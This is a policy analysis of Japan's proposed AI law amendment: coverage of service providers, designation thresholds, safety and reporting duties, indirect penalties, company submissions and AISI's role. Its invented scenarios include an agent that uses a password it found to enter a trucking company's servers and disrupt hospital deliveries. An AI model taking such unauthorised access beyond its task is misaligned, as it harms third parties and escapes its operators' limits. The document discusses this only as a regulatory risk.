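Most companies that sell AI products do not train the underlying model. The group thought it reasonable for the upstream provider, the company that supplies the model as a service, to take the safety measures. It wrote that the government should "carefully consider" before placing the same duties on every company that merely adds to its product an AI whose safety the law has already secured, because doing so could discourage innovation.

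The argument is strongest for misuse, because the upstream provider can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and look for suspicious patterns across all its customers. Thousands of small companies doing the same work separately would spend more and probably do it worse.

But the wording is only a caution against imposing identical duties, not an exemption. The government could still give downstream companies lighter duties, such as reporting accidents or passing on warnings. The lighter treatment also has two conditions, both of which could cause trouble: the upstream provider's AI must already be under the law, and the downstream company must "merely" build it in. The word "merely" suggests that a company that retrains the model could lose the benefit, but the outline does not say how much retraining is too much. Borrowing the EU's one-third threshold would excuse nearly everyone who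 fine-tunes a model.

### Research, development and private use

Members had noted the lack of rules for developing and testing models, but the secretariat's draft of 11 November left open whether and how the law should regulate research, development or the supply of a service. Kyodo reported that day, according to IT Home, that different companies now carry out basic research, build foundation models and serve users, which had made it harder to decide whom to regulate.

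A week later, the group wrote that it would be inappropriate to regulate the development and use of AI as such. It directed the duties at AI service providers. A laboratory that is still training a model, or uses a finished one only for its own research, would seem to be outside the law until it offers a service.

The law could still affect development indirectly. A company that must make its chatbot refuse questions about biological weapons will do some of that work during training, before launch. This indirect effect helps less with unexpected behaviour, which can occur while a company is testing an agent internally. An agent that escapes from a test and enters another company's servers would cause the harm in Kyodo's example even if it had no customers. California's law, by contrast, also covers large developers' internal use of their models.

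The secretariat also distinguished providers of AI services from users. It argued that criminal law and industry statutes already cover much of what users do, while providers face no comparable rules. According to Kyodo, users would not face the penalties. This would exempt a hospital or bakery that buys a chatbot, and possibly a large company that downloads a powerful model and runs it only for its own staff, since that company provides no service to anyone else.

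### Open-weight models with no known developer

At the first meeting, members raised the problem of open-weight models, which anyone can download, whose developers are unknown. For instance, someone may combine or retrain several models and publish the result under a pseudonym. The government cannot order an unknown person to add safeguards, and even a known developer cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

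A law about services partly avoids this problem, because the government can identify and regulate a company that runs the model for customers even if it never finds the developer. But there is no such company when a person downloads the weights and runs them at home. Determined attackers have good reason to do this, since no provider can then see what they are doing or close their account.

The reported outline does not explain how the law would treat the anonymous developer or a known one that publishes weights without running a service. Google, one of the companies that gave evidence, wanted safety standards to apply whether or not a model's weights are open. That would require a rule for publishers of weights as well as for service providers.

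### Designation and the missing numbers

*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology news site Paktechstan, describes the outline presented on 27 November in more detail. According to the article, the government would designate certain Japanese and foreign companies as "specified service providers", taking into account how many people use their services and how capable their products are. AISI would technically assess the products' performance. The article names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek as companies that would be covered if people in Japan used their services enough.

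The shorter reports by Jiji Press and Kyodo do not mention designation. Jiji wrote that the officials apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, which is different from officially naming them. Faisal's account is plausible because it combines the two tests in the 18 November outline and returns to an idea that three of the group's members supported in 2024, but it is still weak evidence for the details of a bill.

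Designation would ease the members' worry about predictability. Japan already designates large online platforms. Under a 2020 law, a platform company whose domestic sales exceed a threshold set by cabinet order must notify METI, which then designates it. The threshold for online shopping malls is 300 billion yen a year. For AI, the threshold could be a number of users, and AISI would test only the services that exceeded it. The government would then not have to test every model in the world, but AISI would look for dangers only in widely used services.

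Kyodo reported that the detailed criteria would come later. The main ones still missing are:

- the tests of capability, the score that counts as high performance, and the tools that testers may give a model
- the number of users in Japan, how to count them, and over what period
- whether the duties attach to a company, a service or a model
- the conditions for exempting specialised services
- how far a downstream company can change a model before it takes on full duties.

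Japanese statutes often leave such figures to a cabinet order, which the government can change without a new vote in the Diet. That suits a technology whose abilities change every few months, but lawmakers might then vote on the duties without knowing which companies would have to meet them.

### Four companies

The following invented companies show how much depends on these missing criteria. Suppose each also offers its product in the EU, South Korea, California and New York.

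- An American laboratory trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its chatbot has eight million users in Japan, and its annual revenue is $5 billion.
- A Japanese developer trained a general model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Two million people in Japan use it, mostly at work.
- A Japanese hosting company runs an open-weight model for 300 corporate customers. A foreign developer trained the model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and offers no service of its own in Japan. The host has not changed the model.
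- A Japanese app maker sells an agent that maintains companies' computer systems. It reaches the American laboratory's model over the internet and has not retrained it.

The American laboratory's chatbot would almost certainly meet the use test, and its model would meet any capability test meant for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose the laboratory also has a stronger model that it gives only to a dozen partners, two of them Japanese banks. If the government counts users by company, the law would also cover the stronger model. If it counts them by model, the laboratory would have duties for its chatbot but perhaps none for the stronger model, even though that model could do the most damage.

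The Japanese developer probably has enough users, so whether the law covers it depends on its model's capability. The model might be excellent at Japanese business letters and mediocre at finding software flaws. A threshold set just below the world's best models would exclude it, but one set at the point where a model first gives a novice substantial help might include it, especially if testers connect the model to hacking software. The developer cannot settle this by comparing itself with the American laboratory, because nobody has decided whether that comparison matters. It could seek an exemption for a version that only drafts contracts, but it would still need to know whether the law covers the general version.

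The outline's wording suggests that the law would cover the hosting company. The company provides an information-processing service using AI, so it is an AI service provider if the model is capable enough and its customers use the service enough. Whether they do may depend on how use is counted, since 300 customers could have 300 accounts or 60,000 employees. The lighter treatment for downstream companies would probably not apply, because the foreign developer provides no service in Japan and Japanese law has therefore not secured the model's safety before it reaches the host.

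The host could then have full duties for a model it did not build. It can filter questions and answers, check who its customers are and close suspicious accounts. Because it holds the weights, it could also retrain the model to refuse more requests, if it has the staff and computers. It may be unable to find out what the developer tested before release. If the duties are too heavy, the host may drop the model, and some of its customers may run the same weights themselves with nobody checking their use. If the host has no duties, it can offer abilities similar to the American laboratory's without the same precautions. The outline does not settle how to divide the work in this case.

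The app maker would probably not have to repeat the laboratory's safety work, but its product creates a risk the laboratory cannot fully control, because the app maker decides which passwords the agent receives, which systems it can change and when a person has to approve an action. If the agent deletes a customer's records or enters a supplier's network, the app maker may learn of it before the laboratory does. A modest duty to limit permissions and report serious accidents would fit the group's reasoning better than full duties or none, but the outline contains no decision on this.

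The app maker's legal position could change if it switched suppliers, even if its product stayed the same. If it replaced the laboratory's model with the one from the Japanese host, its lighter duties would depend on whether the host was covered. If the host had too few users to be covered, there might be no upstream company with safety duties, and the justification for the app maker's lighter duties could disappear.

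The foreign rules produce a different pattern.

| Company | EU rules on models | California, and New York from 2027 | South Korea, Article 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American laboratory | Systemic-risk duties | Large frontier developer | Meets the compute condition; depends on the other two |
| Japanese developer | General-purpose duties; the Commission could designate the model | Not covered | Not covered |
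| Hosting company | Normally no model duties; the foreign developer has them if it puts the model on the EU market | Not covered | Not covered, because the model is below 10²⁶ FLOP |
| App maker | No model duties; can expect information from the laboratory | Not covered | Unclear if its changes count as "substantial" |

The hosting company could therefore have heavier duties in Japan than under any of these foreign rules on models. The EU and the American states mainly regulate whoever trained a model, while Japan's outline covers whoever offers it as a service. The American laboratory could have lighter duties in Japan for its closely held model, which might not count as a service there. California can require the laboratory to assess and report on such a model even if it has no customers.

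## November 2026: the duties, orders and penalties proposed

On 11 November, the secretariat proposed two duties for the companies the law would cover: to make their AI safe and to report to the government. It also proposed two powers for the government, to make recommendations and to issue orders. The outline of 18 November expanded this into five items, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported:

- a duty on companies to take safety measures against the risks of AI
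- a duty to report serious harm, and a government power to demand reports
- government powers to make recommendations and issue orders about safety measures
- penalties for breaching the reporting duty or an order
- a larger role for AISI.

Press reports on the outline presented on 27 November describe much the same structure and add examples of what companies would have to do.

### Safety measures

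The safety duty is meant to address the three specified risks. In Kyodo's examples, as reported by IT Home, a company would have to make its AI refuse questions about cyberattack methods and biological weapons, and prevent it from breaking into other companies' servers.

Companies try to prevent dangerous answers by training models on examples of refusals, running a separate filter over questions and answers, and closing the accounts of people who keep trying to get them. None of these methods is fully reliable, because users find new wording that gets past them. The group proposed a duty to take measures, which suggests that officials would judge a company's precautions rather than treat every dangerous answer as a breach. It has not set a standard for those precautions, such as how long a model should withstand professional testers.

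Faisal reports that providers of AI with offensive cyber abilities would have to verify their users as well as refuse requests that amount to attacks. The Jiji and Kyodo reports do not mention verification. Deciding what a model should refuse is harder for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Few people have a good reason to ask how to make a biological weapon, but security engineers break into their own employers' systems as part of their job and ask many of the questions a criminal would. A blanket refusal would deprive them of help that the government, in its Basic Plan, wants defenders to have. A provider that verified its users could still help a hospital's security team, for example.

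Unexpected intrusion requires different measures, because the user may have asked for nothing dangerous. A company can test an agent in an isolated network, log its actions, and stop it when it tries to reach a system outside its task. It can also limit the agent's permissions, as version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business already recommends. But customers often choose those permissions, and the proposed duties apply to providers.

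### Reporting harm and answering questions

The group split the single reporting duty in the secretariat's draft into two. A company would have to report on its own initiative when serious harm occurred, and also respond when officials demanded a report. The outline, as reported, sets no deadline for either duty and does not define serious harm.

*Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press) refers to reports of serious "incidents", which could be a wider category than the wording of 18 November covers. Suppose a company discovers that its chatbot gave out working instructions for an attack for a week, but finds no sign that anyone used them. Many people would call this a serious incident, but under that wording the company might not have to report it, because no harm had occurred.

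The power to demand reports would apply earlier, because the group wanted the government to be able to collect information when serious harm "may" occur. This addresses the doubt about how early officials can act under Article 16, which members also raised on 28 October. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, one member said that voluntary information-gathering worked only in some areas, so certain disclosures might now need hard law. Even with the new power, officials would have to suspect a danger before they could ask about it. In the chatbot example, the government would not know about the week of dangerous answers, though the company would.

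The group also wanted to limit the burden on companies. It called for clear criteria, rules that fit those of other countries, and procedures that do not duplicate reports under other laws. It said the government should consider how to protect any trade secrets it receives.

### From recommendation to penalty

According to Kyodo, the government would first recommend improvements if it judged a company's measures inadequate, then issue an order if the company ignored the recommendation. A company that disobeyed the order would face a penalty. Published accounts differ on exactly which conduct would be punishable.

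| Account | What would bring a penalty |
|---|---|
| 18 November outline, explanation of the penalties | Not responding to a demand for a report or a recommendation |
| 18 November outline, list of items for the law | Breaching the reporting duty or an order |
| Jiji Press on the 27 November outline | Disobeying an order |
| Kyodo on the finished outline, via IT Home | Disobeying an order that followed an ignored recommendation |
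| Faisal on the 27 November outline | Disobeying an order, or making a false report |

Read literally, the first version would let the government punish a company for ignoring a recommendation, without first issuing an order. The wording is probably loose, because the later reports all require an order before any penalty, as Japanese statutes usually do. The difference would matter to companies because a recommendation usually lacks the hearing and the right to go to court that come with an order.

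Under the outline's list, a company that failed to report serious harm could apparently be penalized without any recommendation or order, though Jiji and Kyodo do not confirm this. If the final bill required an order first, a company could hide an accident without risking a penalty until officials found out and ordered it to report.

### Why the group calls the penalties indirect

The group saw no need to change Japan's policy of promoting the development and use of AI to make the country more competitive. It therefore rejected "direct" penalties for what a company does, or fails to do, when it develops or uses AI. It preferred "indirect" penalties, which would punish a company for not responding to the government.

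Drunk driving carries a direct penalty, for example, whereas the personal information law, like the group's proposal, mainly punishes companies for defying an order.

A direct penalty needs a precise description of the forbidden conduct. Lawmakers would struggle to write one for AI because they cannot know how next year's models will fail. With indirect penalties, they can state the safety duty broadly, and an order can specify what a particular company must change and by when. A company that honestly misjudges a new risk can also correct its mistake before it faces a penalty.

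The drawback is that a careless company gets the same chance. It could launch a model with hardly any testing and, if an accident followed, comply with the government's recommendation and pay no penalty under this law, however much damage the model had done. Its main reasons to be careful beforehand would be the fear of lawsuits and a bad reputation. But victims of a cyberattack may find it hard to prove that a particular model made it possible.

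The stages also take time, and an agent can do damage in minutes. On 28 October, members raised emergency orders and direct penalties as options for cases that affect public safety, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The group has since decided against direct penalties, and the reported outline contains no separate emergency order.

### Are the reported fines and prison terms confirmed?

Faisal gives the only detailed account of the sanctions. By that account, a business that disobeyed an order could be fined up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), and individuals could face up to a year in prison. The government could also inspect companies' premises and publicly name those that failed to follow recommendations or orders.

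No established news outlet or published official text has confirmed any of this. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that the outline of 18 November specified neither the type of penalty nor a maximum. The Jiji and Kyodo reports on the later outline give no amounts and do not mention prison, inspections or naming. Faisal cites The Japan Times only for the point that officials apparently had ChatGPT and Claude in mind.

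The figures are plausible, since officials often copy penalties from similar statutes and Japan's personal information law already sets the same maximums for defying an order: 100 million yen for a company and a year in prison for an individual. Inspections are plausible too. Japanese laws commonly pair them with the power to demand reports, and three of the group's members had proposed inspections in the ruling party's 2024 outline. The figures will remain unconfirmed until the government publishes the bill.

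### What the six companies asked for

On 11 November, the group heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan. The Cabinet Office had asked them how they viewed risks such as cyberattacks and CBRNE terrorism, what they were doing about those risks, and which rules, binding or voluntary, they thought necessary.

The Cabinet Office published four of the six submissions but withheld those of Sakana AI and OpenAI Japan. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the outline follows the wishes of OpenAI, one of the two companies that officials apparently had most in mind. NTT's submission is public, but Nihon Jiji Shimbun could not extract the text from the file and did not report its contents.

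Anthropic Japan was the most open to regulation. It called developers' voluntary efforts insufficient and supported clear rules and government oversight limited to developers of the most advanced models. It proposed that the law require reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also asked that one evaluation of a model and one report be valid in several countries, and that companies' Hiroshima Process reports count towards any legal reporting duty.

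Google warned against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a company offers its AI. It wanted any incident reporting to fit the existing system for cyber incidents and to be limited to cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. It also thought safety standards should apply to every business, regardless of size or home country.

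SB Intuitions asked officials to demand only the information they needed and to avoid an excessive burden on companies that had to submit trade secrets. It also argued that if the law did not cover services provided from abroad, companies that took precautions in Japan would bear an unfair share of the cost.

| Request | The group's outline |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: binding rules only for developers of the most advanced models | Similar, but the duties fall on service providers |
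| Anthropic: compulsory reports of serious incidents | Accepted for serious harm |
| Anthropic: compulsory risk reports every six months | Not among the five items |
| Anthropic: one evaluation and one report valid across countries | Partly; the group wants consistency with foreign rules but does not promise to accept foreign evaluations |
| Anthropic: Hiroshima reports count in law | Not in the reported outline |
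| Google: no duties before release | Unclear; the group has not proposed advance approval, but a safety duty on new services would require work before launch |
| Google: narrow incident reports that fit existing systems | Mostly; companies would report actual harm, and the group wants to avoid duplication |
| Google: safety standards for every business | Rejected for less capable AI and little-used services; accepted for foreign companies |
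| SB Intuitions: protection for trade secrets | Accepted as something to consider |
| SB Intuitions: equal treatment of foreign services | Accepted if people in Japan use the service to a certain extent |

The overlap does not prove that the companies persuaded the group, because members had already called for clear coverage and effective rules for foreign companies at the first meeting, two weeks before the hearing.

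Google's request for no duties before release fits least well with the risks the group chose. A company cannot take back instructions for a weapon after launch, though it can correct a chatbot's bad legal advice. The request is more reasonable if Google means that companies should not have to wait for official approval, because AISI might need months to test each new model. The government could require companies to test models themselves before launch without making them get permission to release them.

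Anthropic's half-yearly reports would help with near misses, because a company would have to describe its risks even when nobody had been hurt. They would be less useful if companies could fill them with general assurances, as they can with the voluntary reports under the Hiroshima Process.

### A larger role for AISI

The outline would write a larger role for AISI into the law but doesn't specify how large. According to Faisal, AISI would assess whether a company's safeguards are adequate and how capable its AI is. The findings on safeguards would help determine whether the company receives a recommendation.

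AISI's testers could check some safeguards from outside. For example, they can open an account and ask a chatbot in hundreds of ways to explain an attack, to see whether it refuses. They would learn much less this way about an agent that misbehaves once in ten thousand tasks. To assess such an agent, they would need the company's logs and test results, and possibly a version of the model without its safety filters. The reported outline does not give AISI a right to any of these.

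Companies have so far worked with AISI voluntarily, and they may share less if its findings can lead to penalties. The government could reduce this problem by requiring companies to provide certain evidence and leaving decisions on sanctions to a minister. It would also have to give AISI more staff and money.

On 10 November, Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister responsible for AI strategy, said the government would also draw on AISI's expertise to work more closely with other countries on assessing risks and sharing information, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported. If AISI trusted an evaluation by its British counterpart, a company might not need to repeat it in Japan. That would partly meet Anthropic's request for one evaluation that is valid everywhere.

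### An agent enters the wrong servers

Suppose the invented American laboratory with eight million chatbot users in Japan also sells an agent that repairs business software. A drug wholesaler in Nagoya asks the agent to restore a data link with a trucking company. The agent finds an old password in the wholesaler's files, uses it to enter the trucking company's servers, and changes their settings. Deliveries to 40 hospitals stop for two days, and some of the hospitals postpone operations.

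The trucking company notices the strange logins. The wholesaler recognises the agent's work and tells the laboratory three days later. As the provider, the laboratory has to decide whether this is serious harm. The group was concerned about serious disruption to society, and lawyers could argue either way about whether postponed operations in one region qualify. The outline also does not specify where the laboratory should send a report, or whether the time limit would start when it first hears of the intrusion or when it confirms the cause.

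The laboratory reports the case after a week. Officials then demand the agent's logs, its pre-launch test results, and details of any similar cases. The laboratory sends the logs but withholds the test results as trade secrets. The group wants to protect trade secrets but has not decided how. Officials might have to accept the refusal, or they might be entitled to the results if they keep them confidential. In the second case, the refusal could be the laboratory's first punishable act.

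AISI tries to reproduce the fault. In 3 of 40 trials, the agent uses a password it found by itself. The laboratory replies that it has updated the agent since the accident and that AISI's trials were unrealistic. The outline has no rule on which version AISI should test and no standard for deciding whether 3 failures in 40 are too many.

The government recommends that the laboratory stop the agent from using any password the customer has not supplied for the task. The laboratory objects that many customers want the agent to find stored passwords, and offers to show a warning instead. The outline does not specify how long the laboratory has to respond, whether officials may publish the recommendation, or whether a company can satisfy it with a different measure.

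If officials reject the warning, they can proceed to an order after hearing from the laboratory. The group has not named the authority that would issue the order, or decided whether the order could suspend the agent as well as require changes. Unless there is an emergency power, the agent may stay on sale during these steps, which could take months.

A laboratory that obeys the order pays no penalty for the original intrusion, and the wholesaler and trucking company have to seek compensation separately. The outline includes a penalty for disobeying the order, but doesn't specify whether it would be a criminal fine, which a court imposes if prosecutors bring charges, or an administrative fine, which an agency can impose directly. The laboratory could also ask a court to cancel the order, but in Japan the order would normally stay in force during the case.

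### Could the penalties move a large foreign company?

The hypothetical laboratory has annual revenue of $5 billion, so it would earn enough to cover the Japanese fine of 100 million yen in a little over an hour. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would cost it $150 million, about 240 times as much. If obeying an order meant giving up a profitable feature, a company that cared only about money would pay the Japanese fine.

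Japan has set much heavier penalties for technology companies before. Under its 2024 law on competition in smartphone software, the Fair Trade Commission can charge a company 20% of its relevant sales in Japan for certain violations. The government could justify a smaller penalty for AI because the safety duty is new and loosely defined. The effect of any maximum fine will depend on whether a company that keeps disobeying an order is fined once or every month, which the outline does not specify.

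The reported sum may still be enough to get companies to answer. A laboratory that has to report accidents in California can send much the same report to the Japanese government with little extra work, and refusing would openly break Japanese law. Some companies ignored earlier inquiries under Article 16, but that law set no consequence for refusing. A binding demand would also make it easier for a company's lawyers to approve disclosures that contracts with its customers would otherwise forbid.

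The fine could be hard to collect from a company in the United States, because American courts generally do not enforce other countries' penalties. Japanese officials also cannot inspect an office in San Francisco without American consent. Executives there would probably not face prison in Japan either, because the extradition treaty between the two countries covers offences punishable by more than one year in prison, and the reported maximum is exactly one year. Japan could prosecute the company's employees in Japan, but they may have had no say in the decision.

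A foreign company with a business in Japan is easier to deal with. Anthropic and OpenAI both have Japanese companies that took part in the hearing, and officials could deliver demands to them. But a sales office may not hold the test results or have the authority to change a model. Japanese company law already requires foreign companies that do continuous business in Japan to register and appoint a representative in the country. The AI bill could also require them to name someone who can obtain technical information and answer for the company.

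Customers may have more influence than the courts. A bank would have to explain to banking supervisors why it was still using an AI service whose provider had not complied with a safety order. Government offices could stop buying the service. If the order could suspend the service in Japan, the company would risk losing its Japanese revenue, which would usually be far more than the fine. This pressure is weaker if customers see no good substitute, and the government itself wants access to the best models for cyber defence.

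The rules would be hardest to enforce against a developer with no office, assets or large customers in Japan. The government could publicise an order and warn people not to use the service. Blocking access to it would be harder, because Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications and the authorities rarely have internet providers block websites. Kyodo's report of 11 November, as relayed by IT Home, treated protecting Japanese users as an unsolved problem if the law was to cover American model developers. Protecting them would be at least as difficult if the developer had no presence in Japan.

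### The timetable for the bill

Jiji Press reports that the government intends to finalise the bill early and submit it to the Diet, but gives no date. Faisal expects the government to submit it during the 2027 ordinary session. Ordinary sessions usually open in January and last 150 days.

The government's overall plan for reforming the rules is due by the end of 2026. The review of the AI Promotion Act is also one of five topics before the prime minister's office's council on AI and digital reform, which first met on 22 October. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the council will produce an interim summary on other subjects by the end of the year and work out stronger AI governance after New Year. The two schedules are compatible if the government publishes the main decisions in December and writes the details afterwards.

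The original Act went from cabinet approval to the final vote in three months. The amendment could follow a similar timetable in 2027, though its penalties may lead to longer debate. The duties would probably start later, because the government would first have to set the capability and user thresholds, and companies would need time to check whether they met them.
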